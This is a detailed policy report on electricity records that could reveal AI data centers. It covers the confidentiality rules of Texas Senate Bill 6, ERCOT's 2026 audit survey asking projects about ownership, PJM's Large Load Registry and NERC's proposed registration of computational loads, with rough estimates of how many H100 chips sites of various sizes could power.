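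These changes make the records somewhat weaker evidence that a project is real, because a developer that risks less money can keep a doubtful request open for longer. If a campus was due to take power in January 2028 and nobody built it, the utility might not have to report the unused capacity until January 2030. ERCOT's own measurements would show that the site was drawing no power, but the capacity could stay reserved for those two years, and an investigator who relied on reserved capacity would count a campus that didn't exist.

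The act lets the commission set most of the financial amounts, but gives it less freedom to change the confidentiality terms. It requires a ban on utilities sharing information about similar requests. The exemption from the Public Information Act is also in the statute, so a commission rule can't remove it.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

A data center next to a power plant can take electricity directly from it, behind the utility's meter. Under the act, this is a net metering arrangement. Because the arrangement can deprive the grid of a plant that other customers rely on, the act requires a review, which rule 25.205 implements.

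The plant's side must notify ERCOT before the arrangement begins. ERCOT studies how the new load and the loss of generation would affect the grid, and must send its results to the commission within 120 days of receiving all the information it requires. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose conditions. If the commission misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

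The conditions must require a plant that previously made dispatchable capacity (power it can produce on demand) available to the grid to make at least that much available when ERCOT directs it to before an expected emergency. The commission may also require that the data center reduce its load during certain events, or that other customers not pay for transmission lines the arrangement leaves underused. The commission must review any condition without an end date at least every five years, which could add new information to the file long after the data center opens.

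The review can help someone searching for data centers because it starts from a power plant with a known location. Unless the commission keeps the plant's name confidential, the decision it posts shows roughly where the new load will be. Outsiders have few ways to learn more, because only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the parties to the arrangement can take part in the proceeding. An environmental group or a researcher can't join to demand documents.

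An early case shows how limited participation can be. Utility Dive reports that, in a dispute over a wind project with two loads beside it, the commission concluded that the second load should not stay online while the first had to cut its demand. The gas producer BKV and a trade group for power companies argued in filings that the commission's approach could discourage future co-location. Commission staff replied that the act gave the two no standing, and the commission didn't address their arguments in its final order.

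The review covers only plants that were operating and registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025. A plant is exempt if its original registration included a large load beside it, even if that load arrived later, or if the data center's parent company already owned a majority of the plant on January 1, 2025. A new gas plant built together with a new data center therefore doesn't go through the review, so the commission has no decision to post.

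If such a campus also requests more than 75 MW from the grid, the ordinary connection duties still apply. If it never connects, ERCOT may receive no large-load file. An earlier House version of the bill would have given faster connections to customers who registered their own generation with ERCOT, provided it could serve their full demand. The final act omits this program, which would have given some developers a reason to put their private power plants on record.

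### The request for more data that the commission refused

In 2025 the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, asked the commission to collect more information about large loads and backup generation. It made the request during work on a separate reporting rule covering generation facilities, transmission-level loads and transmission upgrades. The Sierra Club argued that the information could help the commission and other policymakers because backup generators with different fuels might affect the cost of connecting a site.

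The commission declined the request, and the Texas Secretary of State published the commission's reasons in October 2025. The first was that the request went beyond the "noticed scope" of the rulemaking, meaning the subjects the commission had announced when it invited comments. If an agency adds a new subject at the end, other people can't respond to it, and a court may overturn the result. This objection doesn't prevent the commission from proposing the same requirement in a new rulemaking.

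The commission's other reason for refusing was that more reporting might impose burdens that the statute didn't provide for. That reason is less persuasive for sites that Senate Bill 6 already covers. Their owners must give information about large backup systems to their utilities, which must send it to ERCOT. Sending the commission a copy would take utilities fairly little work, although collecting fuel types or data on smaller systems would take more. The refusal didn't affect ERCOT's access to the backup data, but it removed one way the commission might have collected the data routinely and perhaps published totals.

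### What each party would know about a 300 MW campus

Suppose a project company applies to a privately owned utility for a 300 MW connection and has a second application for the same project in another Texas county. It leases its land, plans 180 MW of backup generators and intends to rent the finished buildings to an AI developer. The table shows what each party could learn from the ordinary connection process and Senate Bill 6. It excludes the Batch Zero checks and the state's 2026 audit questions about ownership.

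| Information | Utility | ERCOT | Commission | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, size and schedule | Has it | Has it | Can ask the utility | Sees only totals |
| Application in the other county | Knows it exists, perhaps not where | Can try to match the two | Can ask the utility | Learns nothing |
| Right to the land | Has proof | Can obtain the proof | Can ask the utility | May find a county record |
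| Study fee and security | Has amounts and dates | Can obtain them | Can ask the utility | Learns nothing |
| Backup generators | Has details after connection | Receives them from the utility | Can ask the utility | May find an air permit |
| AI developer renting the buildings | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose | Learns nothing |

ERCOT can best see the whole project because it can compare applications from different utilities. The commission regulates the utility and can ask for its records, but it has to know there is something to ask for. ERCOT, the commission or the utility might also learn the AI developer's name informally. A project company with no assets may well mention a famous tenant to persuade the utility that it can pay.

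If a reporter asked ERCOT for the file, the exemption for customer-specific information would apply. The utility is a private company, so the Public Information Act doesn't normally cover its records. If the city owned the utility, the reporter could file a request, but Texas law has a separate exemption for the competitive business of public power companies. The reporter would do better to look for the lease in county records and the generators in air permits, but would need to know roughly which county to search.

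The reporter's search would be easier if the campus took its power from a gas plant that was already operating as a stand-alone generator in September 2025. Unless an ownership or registration exemption applied, the commission would have to post its decision, and the reporter could start from the plant's address. If the developer built a new gas plant instead, the reporter would again have to start with permits and land records.

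## The 2026 Texas audit of data centers

Senate Bill 6 doesn't require developers to disclose who owns them. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's electricity authorities to ask for this information and to deny a grid connection to any project that didn't comply. By early December about 95 percent of the 461 projects that ERCOT surveyed had responded, but only six had indicated that they would let the public see their answers.

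### The directive and the pause on approvals

In an August 3 letter to the heads of the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of all data centers advancing through ERCOT's connection process before any more could move forward. He complained that some data centers had failed to answer an earlier state survey of water and power use. Each project would have to report its public subsidies, its electricity and water needs, any power plant of its own, and its efforts to address noise and other effects on neighbors. It would also have to disclose "the ownership and controlling interests in the project".

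ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of large connection requests. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to take power. In a presentation to the commission on August 20, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 projects that had finished every other step and that the pause would hold up before the end of the year. Their combined peak demand over five years was 6,608 MW.

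Steel mills and other large customers could still connect during the pause, and so could data centers under 75 MW. Data centers under construction that already had approval to connect could also go ahead, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that the directive was not a moratorium on development.

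ERCOT asked the commission to let projects stay in its quarterly stability assessments during the audit so that they wouldn't miss their dates for taking power. The commission agreed on August 20, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The audit still delayed some public information. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the audit could affect ERCOT's next long-term load forecast and reliability assessment. ERCOT preferred to publish the forecast late and base it on verified projects.

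On September 14, Abbott told the Texas Water Development Board to join the audit and to enforce its water reporting rules against data centers. He also directed the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental agency, to issue no permits to data center projects until the audits were complete. BIC Magazine (2026) reports that the agency had to update him on its compliance by October 19.

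The permit freeze could affect projects that ERCOT's pause didn't. A campus that runs entirely on its own gas turbines doesn't need ERCOT's approval, but it needs an air permit, and the environmental agency covers the whole state. ERCOT's survey went only to projects that had requested a grid connection, so a fully self-powered campus might have waited months for a permit without receiving the survey's questions about ownership.

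### What ERCOT asked

ERCOT ran two reviews at once. One is the verification of Batch Zero projects described earlier, which uses documents to check whether large projects meet the entry rules. The other is a "community impact" survey, which collects the other information the governor asked for, including ownership, from data centers and cryptocurrency mines that have requested at least 25 MW and don't yet have power.

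The survey went to 247 projects of at least 75 MW and 214 of 25 to 75 MW. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* describes a form with nine sections. Seven of them cover the facility, the reasons for development, public subsidies, water, cooling, effects on the community, and how much of its own power the site will supply. The eighth covers ownership and controlling interests, and in the ninth the developer attests that its answers are accurate. Developers had until October 12 to complete the form.

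Reports differ on how many questions the survey has. Weber wrote on September 14, before ERCOT released the form, that it had about 130. Texas Public Radio reported more than 250, which is the better figure because it describes the published form. ERCOT may have added questions after Weber wrote, or the lower figure may have counted each multi-part question as one.

The smaller projects are probably the most useful addition to the state's records, because sites below 75 MW normally don't enter ERCOT's queue. ERCOT's April list had 157 of them, totaling about 8,766 MW. That is an average of 56 MW, enough for about 43,000 H100 chips, not counting power for cooling. The September count was 57 higher. Some of these may be new projects, but ERCOT had also asked utilities to update their lists, so others may have been missing in April.

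### How much the ownership answers can establish

"Ownership and controlling interests" could mean several things, and Gibson Dunn notes that the governor's letter didn't specify how much detail about corporate structure projects had to give. Suppose a project company belongs to a holding company owned by an investment fund, and a data center developer manages the site under contract. Naming only the holding company would be accurate but nearly useless. A full answer would also name the fund and the developer. Neither answer would identify an AI company that planned to lease the building. The survey has no separate section on tenants, though a developer might mention a tenant under "reasons for development".

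The verification documents may reveal more about tenants. Some routes into Batch Zero require the developer to attest that it has an end-use customer. If that customer is another company, ERCOT may ask for a binding contract between the two, according to its presentation. For projects that rely on an affiliate, it may ask for organizational charts and formation and ownership documents. The customer in the contract could still be a cloud company that rents its computers to someone else.

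Verification also gives ERCOT a person's name, because the attestation form for one route into Batch Zero requires a sworn statement from someone with authority to bind the applicant (ERCOT, 2026). An investigator with access to the completed form could look up what else that person has signed.

None of this applies to the 214 smaller projects, which don't go through Batch Zero. For them, the state has only the developer's account and attestation.

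Even unverified answers become more useful when ERCOT can compare hundreds of them. If six project companies in different counties name the same parent, ERCOT can ask whether they are planning six campuses or one campus with five duplicate requests. Data Centre Magazine similarly argues that ownership information helps to separate funded projects from those merely held as options. Knowing the parent's name doesn't prove that the parent has committed money, but ERCOT can then examine its finances.

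### Why so many projects responded

If ERCOT's 95 percent response rate applies to all 461 projects, about 438 responded and 23 did not. The commission and the water board had released an earlier survey of water and power use in April, but only 28 companies answered it, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

Companies had a legal duty to answer the April survey too. Abbott's letter cites the state budget act as the basis for that duty and calls the failure to respond noncompliance with the law. The most likely reason for the difference in response is that the audit came with a threat to deny connection. The April survey asked operators about water use, and an operator that already has power has less to lose by ignoring the state than a developer still waiting for approval. The permit freeze added pressure, and ERCOT's promise to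 keep individual answers confidential removed one reason to refuse.

ERCOT's pause can't explain all of the survey responses, because it didn't hold back the smaller projects. Even if all 23 missing responses came from the 214 smaller projects, 191 of them, or 89 percent, answered. Their developers may have taken the governor's threat seriously although nobody had specified a penalty for failing to complete the survey. A commission spokesman said only that the state would address cases individually. Large projects that ignore verification, by contrast, lose their place in Batch Zero.

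A survey can have a high response rate and still get incomplete answers. A developer could fill in the sections on water and noise but give only one line on ownership, and ERCOT might still count that as a response. The confidential version of ERCOT's planned report on the survey names the projects that didn't respond, and the commission would need similar detail on partial answers to know how well the ownership questions worked.

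### Six projects open to publication

ERCOT originally planned to publish only totals, but later asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. By the morning of December 3, only six projects, about 1.3 percent of the 461, had indicated that they would be open to it (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*; Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*).

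Chad Seely, the ERCOT senior vice president in charge of the audit, told the commission that developers might be reluctant to share their exact locations. ERCOT had requested GPS coordinates but decided to ask for the county instead. It would make no other concession. Developers must publish both their water use and their electricity demand, or neither.

This change hinders investigators less than it might seem. The average Texas county covers a little over 1,000 square miles, and a 300 MW campus under construction is hard to miss in satellite images of an area that size. Investigators would also look for deeds and tax agreements at the county level. If a county has a dozen projects, the published demand might be enough to tell them apart.

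The public may not learn who controls the sites, even for projects that agree. KEDT lists energy and water use, noise levels and location among the details ERCOT wants to publish. Foxhall's list is similar, and neither list includes ownership.

The state will not list the projects whose developers decline. If it did, reporters could ask each company why it had refused, which would put pressure on companies to answer. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether the developer of a project missing from the published answers declined, ignored the survey or never received it. A developer that agrees becomes one of a handful of examples that reporters and opponents can examine in detail. Most companies therefore have good reason to wait for others to go first.

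Anyone who wants the other answers can request the records, but ERCOT would have grounds to resist beyond the confidentiality rules in Senate Bill 6. ERCOT's own exceptions to information requests include audit working papers, a category defined broadly enough that it might cover survey responses. A requester who is turned down can complain to the commission.

### Whether the questions are too intrusive

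Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, told Houston Public Media that the survey went beyond what ERCOT needs to decide which projects to connect. He accepted the questions about energy and water but expected developers to find those about finances and ownership "very, very intrusive". He thought the survey might lead some developers to build elsewhere.

His point about relevance is weaker for ownership than for some of the other subjects. ERCOT has to plan transmission lines for projects that may be duplicates, and it can't reliably identify the duplicates without knowing which applicants are related. Details of a county tax abatement or outdoor lighting have a less obvious use in a grid study. The governor wanted those details for the legislature, which could have collected them some other way.

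The effect on investment is harder to judge. Hirs worried less about the paperwork than about the signal that Texas was preparing to regulate all of these subjects. The high response rate doesn't show whether the survey deterred investment, because the projects surveyed had already put time and often money into their sites. Any deterrent effect would appear in later requests, where it would be hard to separate from other causes. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on data centers, and KEDT reports that lawmakers have already filed several bills to restrict them. A developer comparing states would probably worry more about a moratorium than about a confidential questionnaire.

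At the December 3 meeting, utility commissioner Courtney Hjaltman argued for publishing the companies' answers. She said developers want to look like good neighbors before the legislature meets, and publication was a way to do that. Seely added that the information would help the public debate. Hjaltman's argument should persuade a company with low water use and its own power supply, but it gives little reason to agree to a company whose figures would alarm the county.

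Residents have a stronger case for openness than the companies do. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote its *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* for people who oppose data centers. The guide says that no single resource in Texas identifies proposed projects and that the biggest difficulty is hearing of one early enough to influence the decision. The Texas Tribune had to rely on private trackers to count at least 248 planned data centers, little more than half the number in ERCOT's survey, which also includes cryptocurrency mines. The guide also helps explain why developers decline to answer, because early publication would give opponents the time they now lack. Publishing answers only once a site has power would suit developers better, but residents would learn of the project too late to influence the decision.

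### What the December reports may add

ERCOT planned to file its reports on the survey and the verification by December 10 and to present them to the commission on December 17. As of December 3, it had released neither. It expected to publish the answers from projects that consented in January.

ERCOT could publish totals that show a lot about ownership without identifying anyone. It could state how many parent companies are behind the 461 projects and how many megawatts the ten largest have requested. If there were only 100 parents, outsiders would know that each had several requests open on average. Weber reports that ERCOT's plans for the results included a "report card" and dashboards, but a dashboard covering only water and noise would not show who controls the sites.

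### Sites the audit doesn't cover

The table shows how ERCOT's part of the audit treats different sites. It leaves out the environmental agency's permit freeze.

| Site | Subject to ERCOT's pause | Gets the survey | ERCOT checks documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW or more, in Batch Zero, no power yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 to 75 MW, no power yet | No | Yes | No |
| 75 MW or more, excluded from Batch Zero | Waits for a later study | No | No |
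| Below 25 MW | No | No | No |
| Already running | No | No | No |
| Self-powered, no grid connection | No | No | No |
| Outside ERCOT's region | No | No | No |

The projects excluded from Batch Zero account for most of the megawatts in the queue. Many will never be built, so an investigator loses little without their water plans. But duplicate and speculative requests are probably most common among these projects, so questions about ownership would have helped ERCOT most here.

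Leaving out sites that already have power is a more serious omission for counting AI chips, because only those sites can be running any. The survey doesn't go to a cryptocurrency mine that already has power and replaces its machines with AI chips. It also doesn't go to a site just under 25 MW, which could power about 19,000 H100 chips, not counting the power used for cooling.

The survey's question about self-sufficiency in power goes only to projects that want a grid connection, so its totals will understate how many Texas data centers plan to generate their own electricity. The audit may also encourage more of them to do so. Maria Faconti, a lawyer at K&L Gates, said in the same Houston Public Media report that some of her clients think the governor may require data centers to bring their own generation and are starting to plan for it. If their data centers end up with no grid connection,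 a later survey of this kind would miss them.

Geography also limits the audit. ERCOT doesn't run the grid around El Paso, in parts of the Panhandle or along much of the state's eastern edge, so developers there didn't have to answer ERCOT's survey, however large their projects were.

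## Registers of large loads at PJM and NERC

ERCOT's audit covers one grid in one state. PJM and NERC are starting lists that cover wider areas. PJM's grid runs from New Jersey to Chicago, and NERC writes reliability standards for nearly all of the United States and much of Canada. PJM's registry records each site's size and connection point but has no field for the owner or tenant, and the public sees only totals. NERC's list is public and names companies, but it doesn't show where their sites are or how much power they use.

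### What FERC allowed PJM to do

According to Kearney, a Reuters reporter, PJM serves 67 million people and has had very little information about how much power data centers use. In August 2026, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a Large Load Registry and a plan for reducing demand when power ran short. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a later year, and the last two fell 6,623 MW and 6,831 MW short of its target. Under the plan, PJM could have ordered utilities in an emergency to cut demand by up to the amount used by new large customers that hadn't arranged for new generation.

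FERC rejected the plan on October 9 because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). But FERC let PJM start the registry on October 12. PJM had made that outcome easier by telling FERC it could approve the registry separately. Kearney reports that PJM may submit a revised plan, but would have to explain why data centers should lose power before other big customers.

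States still decide whose power to cut first. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner urging state regulators to set clear rules for those decisions. The regulators would need to know who the large customers are, so they may become some of the registry's main users.

### Which sites belong in the registry

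PJM's registry covers customers with a combined peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single electrical site. That includes a 60 MW site, which would normally be too small for ERCOT's queue. The registry also includes existing sites, as PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) explains, whereas the Texas survey left out data centers that already had power.

PJM counts affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius as one site, even if they have separate grid connections. It wanted to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large data center into smaller ones. Three 20 MW buildings with the same owner, a few hundred yards apart, count as one 60 MW site. Two 40 MW buildings three miles apart would probably count separately and fall below the threshold. PJM will explain in its manuals how it measures the distance and treats unusual layouts.

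The one-mile rule applies only to affiliated facilities. If an AI company rents three neighboring 40 MW buildings from unrelated landlords, and each landlord holds the electricity account for its own building, none of the buildings reaches the 50 MW threshold. Together they could power about 92,000 H100 chips, not counting power for cooling. In its filing, PJM recognizes that unaffiliated loads close together can jointly exceed the threshold, and leaves the matter for further discussion.

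PJM's definition is broader than the one FERC suggested in its June order. FERC (2026) used the same 50 MW threshold but would have counted only new commercial or industrial customers connected above 69 kV and excluded data centers co-located with power plants. PJM's registry has no voltage requirement and includes co-located sites. It would still miss a site with no grid connection, because no supplier or utility would be there to report it.

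### Who files the information

The company that supplies a data center's electricity, called its load-serving entity, must file the registry entry, rather than the data center itself. This company is often the local utility, but in states with retail competition it may be a separate supplier. The utility that owns the local wires must add any information it considers appropriate for an accurate registry. PJM checks the entries with the utilities and may consult the data center.

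This arrangement probably exists because PJM's agreements already bind suppliers and utilities, while many data centers aren't PJM members. In a July poll, 54 of 66 respondents agreed that PJM needed a registration requirement to assign the cost of new generation to data centers. They agreed less clearly on who should handle registration. PJM's *CIFP Poll Results with Comments* (2026) lists the owners of transmission lines as one option.

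Relying on suppliers may delay some entries, because a developer can apply for a grid connection years before it chooses an electricity supplier. The wires utility could tell PJM about the project earlier, but the rule lets the utility judge what information is appropriate to provide. The registry may therefore cover operating sites and advanced projects better than early-stage ones.

PJM points out in its filing that federal rules against false statements and material omissions apply to the registry, with penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. This should discourage a supplier from reporting 45 MW for a site that it knows will use 70 MW. But a supplier can still leave out information that the registry doesn't request, such as a tenant's name.

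### What the registry records

The table gives the fields in PJM's August filing, with a few related ones combined.

| Field | What it could reveal about an AI data center |
|---|---|
| Customer taking transmission service | Usually the electricity supplier |
| Description of the load | Possibly that the site is a data center |
| PJM zone and local utility area | The general region |
| Delivery points and points of interconnection | Where the site connects to the grid |
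| Peak load and ramp schedule | Its maximum demand and planned growth |
| In-service date for each increment of load | When each stage receives power |
| Backup generation, fuel and permit limits | Details to compare with air permits |
| New generation arranged for the site, with its schedule | Possibly a link to a new power plant |
| Capacity assigned from PJM's emergency procurement | How much of its demand that procurement covers |
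| Reductions at peak times under a state program | Whether it can cut demand |
| Telemetry specifications | How operators measure its demand |
| Names in utility control systems | Which measurements belong to the site |
| Contracts between the customer and supplier | Probably the customer's legal name |
| Contacts at the supplier and utilities | Who might know more about the customer |
| Other details required by PJM's manuals | Depends on what PJM adds |

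These fields could give a regulator a fairly complete picture of the electrical side of a 300 MW campus, including where it connects, when each stage starts and how much power it will eventually use. If the campus plans to start at 100 MW in 2028 and reach 300 MW in 2031, the ramp schedule should show it. The schedule is a better basis for estimating how many chips the campus can run each year than the final 300 MW alone.

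No field is expressly for the name of the data center's owner, operator or tenant. The "customer taking transmission service" is usually the company that buys the service on the data center's behalf. A technology company might appear there if it supplied its own sites through an affiliate. The supply contract should name the data center's legal customer, but that may be a project company or a landlord. The listed contacts work for the supplier and the utilities.

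The last field lets PJM ask for more information, so its manuals could require suppliers to report a site's parent company or main tenant if they know it. PJM would need a reason connected to running the grid. The parent company's name could help it apply the one-mile rule, since PJM can't tell whether neighboring sites are affiliated without knowing who owns them. Asking for the tenant's name would be harder to justify.

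Two of the fields may have little in them for now. FERC rejected the rules for new large customers to arrange their own generation. It also suspended the emergency procurement until February 28, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). If PJM revives these programs, the fields could help match an unnamed data center to a power plant that its developer has announced.

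### Updates and the Energy Department's request

PJM's filing describes the registry as "updated periodically" but gives no interval. An outdated entry could badly mislead a regulator, because data centers often grow in stages and developers change their plans.

The Energy Department wanted PJM to be able to track projects continuously, including whether they enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes the department's filing at FERC as rare. The department aimed to assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it. If a utility pays for generation to serve a 300 MW campus and the developer then cuts the plan to 100 MW, other customers may have to cover the difference.

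The same tracking would also help show how many announced or requested data centers get built. PJM's registry has fields for in-service dates and a ramp schedule, but no separate field for cancellations or reductions. If a supplier replaces "300 MW in 2028" with "200 MW in 2029," the new entry is correct but doesn't show that the project shrank and slipped by a year. PJM would have to keep the old entries to preserve that history. With several years of them, it could calculate a completion rate, which can't be done from ERCOT's monthly totals.

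### Who can see the registry

PJM keeps information confidential if the company supplying it marks it that way. Under its existing data protection rules, PJM may share the registry with authorized state commissions, FERC, PJM's independent market monitor, utilities, transmission owners and electricity suppliers. PJM's manuals will set out who may see which details. For example, PJM plans to let each distribution utility see the entries for its own area.

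An AI regulator isn't on that list, so it would have to qualify for access under PJM's rules or work through an agency that already has it.

PJM plans to give each large load a random identifier, which the distribution utility will pass on to the customer. The identifier would let a power plant's owner link its plant to a data center in PJM's system without PJM having to publish the customer's name. An outsider who saw the identifier would learn little from it.

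The public will get totals, divided by local utility area where confidentiality rules permit. If a rural utility's total rose from zero to 300 MW, a researcher could search the counties it serves for a large construction site. But a total reveals the most about a customer when it is the only large one in the area, so PJM may well withhold that total. Totals for Northern Virginia, which has many large customers, will be easier to publish but much less useful for finding a particular building.

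In its June order, FERC also pushed for some publication. It found that PJM's rules appeared inadequate partly because they didn't require PJM and its transmission owners to regularly post totals of proposed large loads, including totals for each pricing zone. FERC was concerned that customers couldn't see what large loads were adding to their costs. Zone totals would address that concern and also let readers compare growth between PJM's zones.

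### What the November filings would add

Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) explains that PJM had 60 days to answer the June order, with a possible delay of up to 90 days to consult its members. PJM asked for the full 90 days in July, and FERC issued its *Notice of Extension of Time* (2026) on August 14.

In its reply, PJM said it would also use the registry to set a baseline for each large load's current service and would study any request for new or increased service, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), a news site. If a site with a 60 MW baseline wanted 90 MW, PJM would study the extra 30 MW. That could create a record of expansions too small to count as large loads on their own.

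The rejected curtailment plan gave data centers a reason to look small or to claim that they were already operating before the new rules began. Under the November proposal, an existing site might instead prefer a high baseline, because it could then grow further before needing a study. For example, if PJM recorded a former cryptocurrency mine at 100 MW when it was using only 70 MW, the owner might be able to add 30 MW of AI computers without making a new request. PJM would need to compare the registry with actual electricity use to notice.

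PJM also proposed new kinds of transmission service, including two based on "contract demand," a limit on how much power a customer may take from the grid. Contracts for these services could be useful records of data centers beside power plants. If a campus uses 300 MW but arranges to take at most 100 MW from the grid, the contract would show only the 100 MW. An investigator would have to add the power from the plant next door to estimate the campus's full size.

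None of this is in force. PJM asked FERC to make the new services effective on March 16, 2027, and expects to open the first request window for its faster study process in late November 2027. PJM's transmission owners submitted separate proposals, which include rules on cost transparency.

Howland reports that the other grid operators' November proposals focused instead on flexible demand, customers bringing their own generation, and cost transparency. Cost transparency can reveal that a new substation serves a large customer without identifying the customer.

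### Why NERC wants to register data centers

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability standards, under FERC's supervision in the United States. It has traditionally regulated companies that own or run power plants, transmission lines and control rooms. Their customers could also affect the grid, but few were large enough to cause trouble on their own.

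On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 MW of data center demand in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid almost at once. The data centers' own protection systems, not the utility, had disconnected them and switched them to backup power. Some were set to do this after three disturbances within a minute and then stay off the grid until someone reconnected them by hand.

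A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous to the grid as a loss of power plants. Generators briefly keep producing power for the lost demand, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. If either rises too far, protection systems disconnect equipment and the problem can spread. In Virginia the operators brought the voltage back down, but losing several times as much demand in the same way would be harder to control.

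NERC first used alerts, including one on large loads in September 2025. An alert can recommend actions and require registered companies to report what they have done. Utilities were already on NERC's registry, so they had to respond. Because data centers were not registered, NERC could learn about their equipment only from utilities, which often didn't know how it was set up.

The Vanguard USA reports that PJM's November proposal came with rules for large computing loads to stay connected during disturbances, and that the rules were meant to prevent a repeat of an incident in its region on July 22, 2026. That month, FERC also told NERC to submit three things by December 31: initial standards for certain large loads, criteria for identifying those loads, and a plan for further standards (FERC, 2026).

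### What registration would require

A company registered with NERC must meet the standards for its category and show that it complies. Registration is not a license to build or operate. Regional organizations working with NERC can audit the company, request documents and investigate disturbances. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day.

For data centers, the standards would probably cover how equipment responds to voltage dips, what technical models the company must provide and how it communicates with grid operators. A model of a site's power supplies and cooling might help an engineer distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data center. But NERC would collect this information to protect the grid, which doesn't require it to publish a site's electrical design or ask what its computers are used for.

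NERC's main advantage for a national search is that its standards apply in Texas and to federally owned, city-owned and cooperative utilities, most of which fall outside the FERC orders described earlier. A 60 MW data center in Texas is too small for ERCOT's ordinary large-load process and would not appear in PJM's registry, but its owner might still have to register with NERC.

### The April test and its revision

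In April 2026 NERC proposed a new category of registered company, the Computational Load Entity. The draft covered sites with at least 20 MW of demand, a grid connection at 60 kV or above, and more than 1 MW of IT load. The IT load requirement separates data centers from other heavy users of electricity, such as a steel mill, which may draw 200 MW but uses far less than 1 MW for its office computers.

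The 20 MW and 60 kV thresholds resemble those NERC had already adopted for smaller solar, wind and battery plants. Those plants posed a similar problem. Each was minor by itself, but many could disconnect together because their electronics reacted the same way to a disturbance.

According to PJM's August filing, NERC planned to release a second draft of its registration criteria on August 19. According to a later press report, the standards NERC filed with FERC use thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kV. Those numbers are unconfirmed and wouldn't necessarily determine who has to register. The registration criteria are part of NERC's Rules of Procedure, while each standard specifies which registered companies or facilities it covers, so NERC could register companies with 20 MW sites and apply its first standards only to sites of 50 MW or more. Both the criteria and the standards need FERC's approval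 to become binding, so the April thresholds are best treated as a proposal and the higher ones as a possible revision.

NERC would have practical reasons for choosing a higher threshold. It has never regulated this industry, and starting with fewer, larger sites would give its regional staff more time for each one. A company with a single 20 MW data center may also have nobody who knows NERC's rules.

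The Virginia incident is a good argument for the lower threshold. Reuters reported that about 60 data centers dropped off the grid, an average of about 25 MW of lost demand each. Some of those sites were surely larger than average, and a site's lost demand can be less than its peak. Still, a 50 MW threshold could leave out many of the sites that together caused the problem.

It would also remove a lot of computing from the list. A site just below 50 MW could run about 38,000 H100 chips if none of its power went to cooling, and a 20 MW site could run about 15,000. The voltage requirement would exclude some sites too, because utilities often serve smaller data centers through local lines below 60 kV, and serve more of them below 100 kV.

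### Whose name would be public

NERC publishes its compliance registry, which lists each company's name, identification number, region and registered functions. Unless NERC made an exception for Computational Load Entities, anyone could download a list of the companies in the new category, which would be more than ERCOT or PJM now offers the public.

The entry wouldn't normally include a site's address or megawatts, so a company with one 60 MW data center could look the same as one with ten large campuses in the same region. The list might also show when a company first registered, but registration probably comes too late in a project to give much warning.

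It is less clear whether the registered company would be the owner, the operator or the tenant. NERC has separate categories for power plant owners and operators, but its proposal for data centers has only one category, so one name might have to stand for three companies. The registrant would most likely be the company that controls the electrical equipment, since it can change how the site responds to a disturbance. In a leased building, that would often be the landlord or an operator the landlord has hired.

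Under that logic, a tenant could qualify if it installs and controls its own backup power systems, but an AI company that only rents computers from a cloud provider almost certainly wouldn't. NERC also lets companies divide responsibilities through joint or coordinated registrations, which might occasionally reveal more than one of the companies involved.

Many power plant owners appear in NERC's registry under the names of project companies, and data center owners could do the same. The registry would still at least provide a legal name to look up, which PJM's public totals don't include.

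### A 60 MW site and a 30 MW site

The table assumes that every site is in PJM's region and has more than 1 MW of IT load. The last column shows what would happen if NERC also used the unconfirmed thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kV for registration.

| Site | PJM's registry | NERC, April draft | NERC, 50 MW and 100 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW, connected at 138 kV | Included | Included | Included |
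| 60 MW, connected at 69 kV | Included | Included | Left out |
| 30 MW, connected at 69 kV | Left out | Included | Left out |
| 30 MW, connected at 34.5 kV | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 30 MW at 69 kV, with an affiliated 25 MW site half a mile away | Included as a 55 MW site | Included | Left out |

The 60 MW site could power about 46,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling. Its supplier would give PJM the site's connection point, peak demand and schedule, and a state commission with access to that information could find the site fairly easily. A newspaper would see only a total that includes the site. If the site also met NERC's test, the newspaper could find a company's name on the public registry but would have to work out where the company's data center was.

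The 30 MW site could power about 23,000 chips. Under the April draft, its company would be on NERC's list if the site connected at 69 kV, but at 34.5 kV it would be on neither NERC's list nor PJM's registry. Under the higher thresholds, it would be on neither at either voltage, unless it had an affiliated neighbor large enough to bring it into PJM's registry.

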